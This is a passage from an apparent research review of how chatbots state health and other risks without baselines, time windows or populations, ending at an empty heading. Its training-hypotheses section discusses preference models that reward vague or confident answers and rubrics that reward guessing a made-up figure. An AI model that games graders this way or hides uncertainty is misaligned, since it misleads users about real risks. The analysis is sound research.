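Each MAPPinfo item scores 100% if the text fulfils it and 0% if it doesn't, though some items can score 50%. Six items concern transparency, so a text could include all the anchors for every risk and still lose more than a quarter of the marks. No item is specifically about the time window. A low score therefore indicates poor health information in general and can't be converted into a rate of missing anchors.

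### Chatbot answers about cancer screening

The most thorough test of chatbots against these standards is by Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*. In June and July 2024, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large about screening for breast cancer with mammography and for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test. All three models were available for free in Germany at the time.

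The researchers identified six things a person needs to know before deciding on screening. They wrote a prompt for each at three levels of "informedness", meaning how precisely the prompt asks for the right information. These are three of the six:

| What the person needs to know | Low: asks for | Moderate: asks for | High: asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a single probability refers to | The chance | An explanation | The reference conditions |
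| The size of the benefit | The advantage | A probability | An absolute effect |
| The size of the harm | The disadvantage | A probability | An absolute effect |

There were 18 prompts for each test. The three models each answered every prompt 20 times, giving 2,160 answers. Raters who didn't know which model or prompt had produced an answer scored it with MAPPinfo and with ebmNucleus, a scale the researchers based on the German guideline. On ebmNucleus, 18 of the 27 points are for the core of a screening decision, including the numbers for benefits and harms and whether the answer explains what a single probability refers to.

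More informed prompts produced much better answers. Prompt informedness accounted for 75% of the variation in ebmNucleus scores that other factors in the analysis didn't explain, and 19% for MAPPinfo. This suggests that the models could often supply the missing information but did so only when the prompt asked for it. Even with the most informed prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum, and Mistral's model did only somewhat better.

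In October 2024, the researchers asked 300 adults in Britain to use the same models to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening. Each person could send up to four prompts and sent three on average. The median prompt was seven words long. People who received no advice on what to ask got answers that scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus (about 3.5 points out of 27).

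The task was partly responsible for the low scores. Participants were looking for information about screening in general, but many points depended on the benefits and harms of a specific test. Rebitschek and colleagues say this affected 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus and 8 of the 38 on MAPPinfo. If those points were excluded and participants had earned all their marks on the remaining ones, their scores would still have been at most about 39% and 22%.

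Half of the participants also saw a short reminder to "consider the OARS rule", which explained that they needed to know their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how "steady" (likely) these were. The reminder raised scores on both scales by a little under half a standard deviation, but the answers still fell well short of the standards. It made prompts only about one word longer on average. It didn't mention a time window, a population or a comparator. A version that did might work better, but the study didn't test one.

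In the group without the reminder, people with more education and more experience of language models got more useful answers, as measured by ebmNucleus scores. People who often used the models for health questions got lower scores, other things being equal, so frequent use apparently doesn't teach people what to ask for.

#### How far to trust the scores

The two raters often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the 2,160 answers, kappa was 0.41 on MAPPinfo and 0.38 on ebmNucleus, which the researchers considered too low. A third rater then settled the disagreements, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.94 between this rater and the earlier ones. That figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because when two raters disagree on a yes-or-no item, a third has to agree with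 one of them.

The ratings of the 300 laypeople's answers were more consistent on ebmNucleus, with a kappa of 0.71, but not on MAPPinfo, at 0.44.

The 2,160 answers also came from only 36 different prompts on two topics. Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's answers to it vary, but gives little evidence of how the model would answer questions on other topics, such as statins or flood insurance.

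The main limitation for measuring missing anchors is that Rebitschek and colleagues report total scores, without separate scores for the reference class or absolute numbers. Neither scale has a separate item for the time window. A score of 13% could come from answers that almost never name a population, or from answers that name one fairly often and lose their points elsewhere. The models are also more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence of what a chatbot would tell people now, though they are good evidence that people who asked short questions in 2024 got poor information about screening.

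### Numbers and limits lost in summaries

Chatbots often answer questions by summarising research, and a summary can leave out an anchor that the original contained. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as "generalized" if it was a generic (a claim about a category with no quantity), was in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "The drug reduced strokes in 12% of participants" might become "The drug reduces strokes".

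The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one. The table shows the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, that had a generalized conclusion. One prompt asked only for a summary, and another also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
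| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of these models generalise more. A user who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may therefore get a broader claim, with no sign that anything is missing. Results also varied widely between models. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, while LLaMA's summaries nearly always made a general claim.

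The odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

This study is more relevant to the population than to the other two anchors, but it doesn't directly measure whether models name one. Its coding counts "Statins prevent heart attacks in people with diabetes" as generalized, although the sentence names a group. It counts "The drug reduced strokes" as restricted because the sentence is in the past tense, although it names no group. The coding also ignores comparators and time windows. The newest models date from early 2025, and the large gap between Claude and LLaMA makes it risky to assume that later models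 behave like either.

In a smaller experiment, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews (*Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*) asked ChatGPT to play a doctor explaining the risks of six procedures, such as chemotherapy and a liver biopsy, to an average patient. They uploaded a patient article from Harvard Health, a scientific paper with more detailed risk figures, or both. They then checked the explanations for 50 items from the papers, 30 of them numbers.

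When given only the paper, ChatGPT removed every number. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and fatigue in 90%, but ChatGPT wrote "Patients may feel very tired or weak". When given both documents and the same prompt, it used none of the 50 items. The researchers then named both files in the prompt and told ChatGPT that it could include useful details from the paper. It used 47 of the 50 items, including 27 of the 30 numbers. Results with GPT-5 were almost identical.

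This fits Rebitschek and colleagues' finding that the prompt largely determines what a chatbot includes. But each model had only one attempt per procedure and condition, and a second person checked the coding only for chemotherapy. The paper also gives the chemotherapy result as 12 out of 12 items in one place and 9 out of 9 in another. The first prompt asked for a short, easy explanation, so ChatGPT may have left out the numbers because it treated them as hard to read.

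Ahamed and colleagues counted a number as present if it was within one or two percentage points of the original. "Fatigue affects 90% of patients" would therefore get full credit, although it has no comparator or time window. Their 94% is the rate at which models copied details from a paper, and it doesn't measure any of the three anchors.

### Audits of newer models

Studies published in 2026 often tested older models, and those that tested newer ones looked for other faults.

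Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management*, came closest to applying the IPDAS standard to AI. Endometriosis is a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. In October 2025 they gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity one prompt, "Generate a patient decision aid for individuals with endometriosis", and compared the results with five decision aids by health experts.

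All ten aids described the condition and the options. Three of the five expert aids gave figures for the uncertainty around outcome probabilities, but none of the AI-written aids reported any such uncertainty. But Pittet and colleagues applied only the criteria for qualifying as a decision aid and for certification. They didn't score the items on the reference class, time period and denominator, so their table doesn't show whether the AI-written aids had any of the anchors. The researchers published the five AI-written texts as an appendix, so someone could score them on those items in an afternoon.

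Radiation would be another good test, because the harm from a scan may appear decades later. In *Talking risk*, a poster from an Australian hospital network, Gutowski, Carrion and Badawy (2026) set out to evaluate how well language models explain radiation risks to patients, but the published abstract gives no results.

A larger audit in BMJ Open attracted more attention. It checked accuracy, references and readability, and rated half of the models' answers as problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) explains that the researchers tested free models from February 2025 with questions designed to draw out misleading answers. The 50% figure therefore probably overstates how often ordinary questions get bad answers. It also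 doesn't measure how often models leave out anchors, because a true but incomplete risk statement could pass a check for accuracy.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used 100 real conversations about health from each of four countries. Between 27 and 36 per country fell into the study's high-risk band for safety. The researchers then identified what made those answers dangerous, such as failing to refer someone to a professional or recommending a harmful remedy. Their labels weren't designed to catch a missing anchor, which is a less dramatic fault.

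There is even less evidence outside health. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues included floods, gambling, restaurants and trips to see the northern lights in their test of risk words, but the models could only choose from fixed phrases, so they could not include or omit an anchor. The experiment on decisions about money, careers and legal disputes scored recommendations and risk ratings. Neither study shows how often a chatbot gives a time period when it calls an investment "high risk".

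Nor do the refusals to give numbers that Jackson and colleagues counted, since an answer with a number can still lack every anchor.

### How human writers compare

A high rate of missing anchors would mean little if human writers left them out just as often. The evidence on how often they do is mixed and depends heavily on who is writing and why.

Online cancer risk calculators ought to do well, because their whole purpose is to state a risk. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* examined 39 of them in 2019. Besides the time window, it recorded several other features:

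| Feature | Share of the 39 tools |
|---|---|
| Gave an absolute risk, in numbers or words | 80% |
| Specified the time window | 56% |
| Gave a number | 59% |
| Gave no number | 41% |
| Compared the user with other people | 44% |
| Warned that population data may not fit an individual | 39% |

More than two in five tools left out the time window. The audit didn't record how many gave the user's risk in a different situation, such as after quitting smoking, or how many named the population behind the estimate. It also didn't report how many tools had several features at once, so between 0% and 44% could have had both a time window and a comparison with other people.

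People who write health information for a living don't necessarily do better. Lühnen and colleagues recruited 18 organisations in Germany and Austria, including self-help groups, health websites and public institutions. All had access to the German guideline, and half also received a 31-hour online course on applying it. Each organisation then had at least ten months to write one text about a health decision.

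Texts from the trained group scored 30.2% on MAPPinfo, compared with 22.7% for the others. The difference of 7.6 percentage points was not quite significant (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 15.3, p = 0.055), and the trial had fewer participants than planned. One of the trained group's eight texts presented the benefits appropriately, and one did so for the harms. None of the other group's eight texts did either.

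These scores can't be compared fairly with the 17% that laypeople got from chatbots, although they are slightly higher. The organisations chose their own topics and had months to write, while the chatbots answered questions of about seven words in seconds. The checklist also gives marks for naming authors and funding, which are rarely relevant to a chatbot's answer. In both studies, though, the writing fell far short of the guideline. Lühnen and colleagues found that a lack of time and money was one of the main obstacles for the organisations, especially in searching the research literature. That obstacle should matter less for a chatbot that can search for and read studies quickly.

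The best human writing is much better. Berghold and colleagues rated five decision aids for high blood pressure from 1 (the aid doesn't meet the item) to 4 (it fully does):

| Item | Real General Practice | Healthwise | SHARE TO CARE | NICE | IQWiG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the group of patients | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives event rates | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Same time period across options | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
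| Same denominator across options | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Three of the five decision aids did well on all four items, so a text for patients can include the anchors. Healthwise, an American provider, got the lowest rating on every item. Real General Practice, from the UK, did reasonably well on everything except the time period. One reviewer rated the aids and a second checked the ratings, but five aids on one condition are too few to represent decision aids in general.

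Chatbots may leave out baselines and time horizons no more often than ordinary health websites do. They probably leave them out much more often than good decision aids do, although nobody has scored chatbots and decision aids on the same items.

| Study | Texts | Comparator | Time window | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebitschek and colleagues | Chatbot answers on cancer screening | Only within a total score | No separate item | Only within a total score |
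| Peters and Chin-Yee | AI summaries of research | No | No | Indirectly |
| Ahamed and colleagues | AI explanations of six procedures | No | No | No |
| Pittet and colleagues | AI and expert decision aids | No | No | No |
| *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* | Online risk calculators | Other people only | Yes | No |
| Berghold and colleagues | Human-written decision aids | Yes, between options | Yes | Yes |

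The only row with all three anchors concerns human writers.

### A way to count all three

A study to fill this gap would need a sample of questions, rules for coding the answers, and a check that coders apply the rules consistently. The design and numbers below are suggestions.

#### Questions and models

Researchers could collect 600 questions from real conversations whose users have agreed to share them, half about health and half about subjects such as money, travel, home safety and law. They should keep the users' wording, even when it is short or vague, because questions written by researchers tend to be more precise. The screening study shows how much that precision changes the answer.

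Each model would answer each question once in a new chat. If 10% of its answers were complete, a sample of 600 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7.6% to 12.4%. Adding questions would improve the estimate more than repeating them. If repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), 20 of them contain about as much information as two answers to different questions. Asking perhaps 100 questions five times each would be enough to show how much answers to the same question vary.

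The researchers could also rewrite those 100 questions to test the effect of wording. They could follow *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which changed "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" to "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" and also varied how the questions were framed. Another version could ask for the baseline and time horizon directly, which would show whether a model that leaves them out by default can supply them when asked.

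The models should include the free versions that most people use as well as the strongest paid ones. For comparison, the same coders could score the first web page that a search engine returns for each question.

#### Coding rules

Coders would first mark every risk statement in an answer. They would then record whether the statement gives an absolute risk and code each anchor as stated, implied, missing or not needed:

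| Anchor | Stated | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | "compared with not taking the drug" | "raises your risk" |
| Time window | "within ten years", "per flight" | "a 7% risk" |
| Population | "women aged 50 to 69 who have never smoked" | "your risk", "some people" |

A risk statement needs a comparator when it concerns a change or when the user is choosing between options, but not when it only describes how common something is, as in "About 6 in 100 people in the UK get bowel cancer in their lifetime".

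The hardest decision is when to count an anchor as implied. If a 62-year-old woman asks about her own risk and the answer begins "At your age", the population is at least partly clear. Depending on how strict they are, coders could find an implied anchor in almost any sentence or in none. One solution is to have two coders separately write out the unstated anchor, using only the question and the answer, and to count it as implied if they write the same thing and as missing otherwise. An expert can also mark a time window as not needed if the choice of window hardly affects the figure, as with wound infections after an operation.

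A baseline that readers have to guess should count as missing, even if their guesses are right on average. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study of a live story on the BBC News website, found that readers given only a relative risk were on average correct about the absolute risk, whereas people without a baseline in the earlier experiments guessed too high. But a correct average can hide large individual errors. If the true baseline is 6 in 100, half of the readers could guess 1 and the other half 11, and the average would still be right. The researchers also warn that the average could be wrong for risks that people commonly misjudge.

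The study should report one rate that counts only stated anchors and another that includes implied ones. The definition of "implied" hardly matters if the two rates are 10% and 15%, but it determines the result if they are 10% and 60%.

A score for how often models include the anchors needs a separate check for accuracy. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by inventing a figure and attaching a comparator, a time window and a population to it.

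#### Agreement between coders

Two coders who don't know which model wrote an answer should code all of them independently, after practising on 50 that aren't part of the sample. Kappa compares the agreement they reach, p₀, with the agreement they would reach by chance, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two coders each mark the time window as missing in 90% of statements. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they agree 91% of the time, kappa is only 0.5. Raw agreement looks excellent mostly because nearly every statement falls into the same category, so the study should report both raw agreement and kappa for each anchor.

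Coders could reasonably revise the instructions and practise again until kappa reaches 0.7 for every anchor. The first round of the screening study would not have met that threshold. Narrower questions should raise agreement, because "Does this sentence name a period?" requires less judgement than "Does this text present the benefits appropriately?" A third coder can settle the remaining disagreements, but the published kappa should be calculated before that step.

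#### An example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to charge an e-bike overnight and gets this answer (the answer and its figures are invented):

> Charging overnight increases the risk of a fire. Battery fires are rare, affecting about 1 in 20,000 e-bikes a year. Using a cheap replacement charger makes a fire four times as likely.

The coding might look like this:

| Statement | Absolute risk | Comparator | Time window | Population |
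|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging overnight increases the risk | No | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| About 1 in 20,000 e-bikes a year | Yes | Not needed | Stated | Stated |
| Four times as likely with a cheap charger | No | Implied | Implied | Implied |

For the first statement, one coder wrote "charging during the day" as the comparator and the other wrote "unplugging the battery when it is full", so the comparator counts as missing. For the third, both wrote "the charger that came with the bike", and both took the period and the population from the sentence before. The third statement still gives no absolute risk, because the 1 in 20,000 is an average over all e-bikes, including those with cheap chargers, and isn't the baseline for bikes with the original charger.

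If only stated anchors count, one of the three statements is complete. But the user asked about charging overnight, and the only statement about that has no anchors and no number. The study should therefore also record whether the answer gives a complete risk statement about what the user asked, which this one doesn't. A complete version would be "Of every 100,000 e-bikes that people charge overnight, about 6 catch fire in a year, compared with about 4 of every 100,000 that people charge while they are awake."

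A fact-checker would then look for the source of the 1 in 20,000. If the true figure were 1 in 2,000, the second statement would still get credit for including the anchors, but it would be marked inaccurate.

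## Why training might produce incomplete risk statements

Researchers have only partly observed how models leave out baselines and time horizons, so any explanation is a hypothesis. Five are plausible. Models may copy the omission from their training texts. Preference training may favour vague answers. Graders may penalise a wrong figure more than a missing one. Developers may train models to be careful about sensitive subjects. Users may ask questions too short to answer precisely. All five could be true at once, but they would need different fixes. For instance, better training texts would do little if preference training then undid what the model learned from them.

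### Copying the sources

The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, so if most sentences about drugs and diets use phrases like "cuts the risk by 30%" without a baseline or time horizon, the model will usually leave them out too. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so the closest available evidence is how often news stories, press releases and research abstracts omit this information.

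News stories about treatments often leave out the absolute effect. *Quality of information in news media reports* (Oxman, Larun and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that had rated such stories and estimated that 53% put a number on the effect and 17% gave an absolute effect (95% confidence interval 4% to 49%). *Lay media reporting of rosiglitazone risk* examined coverage of a diabetes drug suspected of harming the heart. Of 87 articles that clearly reported the heart risk, 51 gave it as a number. Almost all of those numbers were relative risks, and only about 4% of the articles with a number told readers whether it was relative or absolute.

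Journalists inherit some of these gaps. Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019), in *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases*, followed 170 press releases from five countries into 496 news stories. A base rate appeared in 32% of the releases and 36% of the stories. When a release gave the base rate, 69% of its stories did too on average, compared with 22% when it didn't. For the control group, which is often the comparator, the figures were 53% and 9%. (Some of this link may exist because certain studies make the baseline easy to find, which helps press officers and journalists alike.)

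The trouble can start even earlier. Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Communicating health risks in science publications*, argue that it often lies with the researchers themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting of abstracts in studies that used routinely collected data*, checked 222 abstracts of drug studies published in 2018:

| What the title or abstract reported | Share of abstracts |
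|---|---|
| Population, in the study's aim | 84% |
| Comparator, in the study's aim | 45% |
| Length of follow-up | 36% |
| Absolute risk | 51% |
| Relative risk | 82% |

*Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* (Stang and Rothman, 2023) used a program to search 385,867 abstracts. Among those from 2015 to 2021 that gave an effect measure for a yes-or-no outcome, only 2.7% gave both a relative and an absolute one. But the program looked for specific measures, such as a hazard ratio or a risk difference, and would apparently miss an abstract that reported deaths in 12% of one group and 8% of the other. Readers could therefore probably work out the absolute effect from more than 2.7% of these abstracts.

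Other sources report risk more completely. *Cancer Risk Communication in Mainstream and Ethnic Newspapers* (Stryker, Fishman and colleagues, 2008) examined American cancer coverage from 2003. Only 42% of mainstream stories about the risk of getting cancer gave a number, but 71% of those included an absolute risk and 41% a relative one. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* found that 71% of drug companies' press releases from 2005 reported the follow-up time. Of the 39 online calculators in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*, only one gave a relative risk, and it also gave the absolute risk. Relative risks without absolute risks seem to appear mainly in texts about the effects of treatments.

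An explanation based on imitation must also account for why models favour one habit of reporting risk over another, since they have clearly learned both. Rebitschek and colleagues got much better answers about screening when their prompts asked for absolute effects. Perhaps models imitate magazine articles when a question is ordinary and textbooks when it is technical, because the question resembles the way those texts begin.

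Researchers could test whether models learn these omissions from their training text. If they do, a model that copies abstracts should omit the time window more often than it omits the population. A model that copies public health websites should usually give no number, because Brown and de Barra report that these sites typically describe benefits without one. When the sites do give a number, it is often an upper bound, such as "up to 30%", and a model that learned from them might repeat that phrase. Above all, a model that has been through only the first stage of training should leave out details such as the baseline and time window about as often as the finished chatbot does.

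### A preference for vague answers

Preference training could cause omissions even if the source texts were complete. A preference model gives each answer a score, s. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose that deleting the baseline raises an answer's score by 0.2. The formula then predicts that people would choose the incomplete version 55% of the time, which is barely a preference. Training can magnify it, though. Developers usually limit how far this training moves a model from its starting point. If β is the strength of that limit, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing the incomplete version by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, a model that used to omit the baseline half the time would omit it 88% of the time. (These figures are invented, and real training may stop well short of the ideal.)

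Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether preference models favour vague answers. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to be vaguer, and then rewrote the vague version to be more specific. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so that any traces of rewriting would be in both. Preference models and people then chose between them, and the researchers calculated two rates:

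Skew = pairs in which the model prefers the vague answer ÷ all pairs

Miscalibration = pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of three people ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model chooses the vague answer in 6 of 10 pairs and people choose it in 2. The skew is 60%. The miscalibration is 40% if those 2 pairs are both among the model's 6, and 80% if neither is.

Four preference models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time on average. Their miscalibration was above 50%, so they matched people's choices about as well as random guessing would. The study also covered length, list formatting, jargon and excessive agreement with the user. Across all five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated versions (an average correlation of −0.12), while the preference models were more likely to choose them (+0.36). This suggests that the problem comes more from using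 preference models to stand in for people than from people's own tastes.

None of this work was about risk. The 100 questions in the vagueness test concerned research on language processing, such as "How has clarification question generation been studied in the NLP community?" The three judges were the researchers themselves. In this study, a vague answer is one that touches on many topics without going into any, which is different from one that lacks a baseline. In one of the paper's illustrations, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, but it doesn't specify whose risk, by how much or over what period. A preference model could therefore stop favoring vague answers and still give no higher scores to answers that include a baseline and time horizon.

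To reduce preference models' skew towards vague answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, made the losing answer vague, and retrained the models on 1,000 of these new pairs. The skew fell by 29.8 percentage points and miscalibration by 22.7 (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0), with almost no loss on a general test of quality. The retrained models still disagreed with the researchers in more than a quarter of pairs. Researchers could use the same method for risk statements by deleting the baseline or time window from the losing answers.

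Newer preference models also have biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five on mathematics and general knowledge, including the top model in a standard ranking. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one.

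A preference model's bias towards confident wording could make risk statements either more or less complete. The model might reward "5 in 1,000 women within ten years", which sounds confident and includes a time horizon. It might also penalise "This figure comes from women aged 50 to 69 and may not fit you", which names the population but sounds hesitant.

A complete risk statement is longer than an incomplete one, and some preference models penalise length. Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to maths problems from about 171 words to 477. An older preference model gave the padded versions higher scores, but several newer ones gave them lower scores, sometimes lower than that of a short wrong answer. This overcorrection could also lower the scores of complete risk statements, but a baseline and a time window add perhaps 15 words, and nobody has tested whether so small a difference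 matters.

People might also prefer incomplete statements themselves, and an accurate preference model would then learn that preference. The experiment on the BBC News website in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its 1,093 participants read that mushrooms lowered the chances of mild cognitive impairment either "by 50%" or from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. The two groups found the story equally interesting and easy to understand. But each participant rated only one version, while the people who supply preference data choose between two answers side by side. They could choose "50%" without a baseline because it sounds more impressive, as the Cochrane reviewers' results on persuasion would suggest.

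### What graders can mark wrong

"Statins reduce heart attacks" can't contain a wrong baseline, because it doesn't contain a baseline. A model that adds one takes a chance. Suppose the added figure is right with probability q, earns b marks if it is right, and loses c marks if it is wrong. Adding it pays only if q × b is greater than (1 − q) × c, which means:

q > c ÷ (b + c)

If b and c are equal, the model needs to be more than 50% sure of a figure to gain by adding it. If the grader gives no marks for a figure that nobody requested, b is zero and the model can never gain by adding it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vagueness has a similar origin, because vague claims are harder to prove false and so receive fewer penalties.

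Some grading works roughly like this. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) uses a rubric with seven parts, one of which includes the line "What the answer omits is not scored here." Numerical accuracy counts for 1.25 times as much as most other parts. A separate part deducts marks if the answer ignores something the user requested, so a missing baseline loses marks under that part only if the user asked for one. This rubric evaluates one health system and isn't evidence of how developers train chatbots.

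*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by contrast, argues that many tests reward guessing. They mark an answer simply as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake and guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten influential tests the paper reviews, only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A model trained to do well on such tests should therefore invent a baseline rather than leave it out.

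The two arguments are compatible if they apply to different questions. When a test question is about the lifetime risk of bowel cancer in the UK, a model can gain marks by guessing the figure. Someone who asks "Is bacon bad for me?" hasn't requested a number, so a grader who checks facts can only deduct marks for including one. A model trained on both kinds of question could learn to guess when a user asks for a figure and to leave figures out otherwise.

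Rubrics can reward a guess when no evidence exists. In one task from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the user wanted a single definitive probability that a treatment would prevent an illness, but the evidence supplied included no prevention trials. A Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave 15 of its 100 points for a percentage to one decimal place, 15 for avoiding any hedging, and 20 for answering "0.0%". An honest reply that no estimate was possible would have lost marks. The researchers designed their tasks to break automatically written rubrics, so this example doesn't show how often rubrics fail.

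If models omit figures because they might get them wrong, supplying verified figures should reduce the omissions. ChatGPT removed every number from the papers that Ahamed and colleagues supplied, which counts against this explanation. But a habit of omitting figures, formed when training penalized errors, might persist even when the model has the correct figures, so the result weakens the hypothesis without ruling it out.

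### What published rules and rubrics ask for

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes its 5,000 questions, each with criteria that physicians wrote. One criterion adds 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that the final score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

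The questions fall into seven themes: emergency referrals, depth of response, uncertainty, suiting the user's expertise, seeking context, global health, and tasks with health data. None is specifically about the size of a risk. Criteria for particular questions could still require a baseline or a time period, and a search of all the criteria would show how many do.

*Position* (2026) sorted the 1,135 criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, for a different purpose. It found that 881 had support in clinical guidelines and 150 concerned non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for context. A criterion can have guideline support and still lack an anchor, since a guideline could support "recommends a statin", which contains no number.

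Other rubrics pull in different directions:

- *Health-SCORE* (2026) includes criteria that reward asking for missing information and fail a definitive answer when too little is known. Another fails answers that are long or have "excessive details", which a strict grader could apply to a baseline.
- *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives each Chinese medical case 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some check whether the answer takes account of the patient's age, sex and occupation, which is close to requiring a population.
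- *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) instructs a model to write rubrics that require any specific items listed in the evidence, such as drugs and doses. If the evidence listed a ten-year baseline risk, the same instruction could make that compulsory too.

Developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for this. Blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists headings from the 2025 version, including "Express uncertainty", "Do not lie" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". None of the listed headings mentions baselines or time periods. The one about assumptions comes closest, because a model that followed it fully would state the group and period it assumed. "Express uncertainty" helps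 less, because a model can satisfy it by adding "may" without giving a baseline or time period.

### Caution about sensitive subjects

Another heading in the Model Spec is "Provide information without giving regulated advice", meaning advice that a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser needs a licence to give. A model trained to avoid such advice might learn to avoid "your risk is 12%", which looks like a diagnosis, and write "smoking raises the risk" instead. It might also learn to withhold numbers that could frighten people. The most direct evidence is that models in Jackson and colleagues' study gave fewer numbers when the patient was anxious or the condition was serious.

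There is weaker evidence that models treat subjects differently. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested risk words, changing only the setting, for example from cancer to restaurant recommendations, could change how well the models' words matched the numbers. The setting mattered less when the prompt included summary figures. Sensitivity may not explain the effect, because cancer differs from restaurants in many other ways.

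The same paper cites research by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, which doesn't sound like excessive caution. Caution is also a poor explanation for a missing baseline when the risk is small. "This drug doubles your risk of liver damage" is frightening, and adding "from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000" would calm most readers, so a model trained to avoid causing alarm should include it.

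Researchers could use invented products to test whether caution leads a model to omit baselines and time horizons. They could describe a drug that injures the liver of 3 in 1,000 users within a year and a suitcase whose lock breaks for 3 in 1,000 owners within a year. They would supply the same table of figures for both, including the rates for rival products, and ask "Is it risky?" If the model omits baselines and time horizons more often for the drug, caution could be the reason. The model could also be imitating how people write, which differs between drugs and luggage, so the researchers should also test the model as it was before its later training.

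### Questions without an age or a period

A short question such as "Is ibuprofen bad for my heart?" leaves out the person's age, the dose and how long they plan to take the drug. The model can ask for these details, make assumptions and state them, or write something that fits almost everyone, such as "Ibuprofen can raise the risk of a heart attack." The last option is the easiest to write and answers the user immediately. A rater comparing it with a reply that only asks questions may well choose it.

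*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two models' replies to a user who wrote "My baby has a fever." The first model, trained on long lists of separately scored criteria, replied with 10,890 characters, and a grading model marked the reply as failing both of the criteria that physicians had written. The second, trained on criteria grouped into larger units, used about half as many characters and met both. One of the long lists had 32 items for a single question about pain after a car accident. With a list that long, a model can earn marks by mentioning everything that might apply instead of finding out what does. The fever comparison is only one example, and the researchers chose it to illustrate their method.

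Some graders reward models for asking questions, as HealthBench's context-seeking theme and the *Health-SCORE* criteria show. But they may not treat failing to ask as a serious fault. *Does the Citation Matter?* ranked the HealthBench themes by danger and put context seeking in the lowest group, where a poor answer was often generic or incomplete.

Short questions can't explain every missing anchor. A model that doesn't know the user's age can still write "Among people in their sixties, about…" and let the user judge whether it applies. It also doesn't need the user's age to state the comparator in the ibuprofen example, which is usually not taking ibuprofen. If short questions do cause some of the omissions, models should omit the population more often than the comparator, and adding "I'm 62" to the question should lead them to state the population.

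### An experiment to separate the explanations

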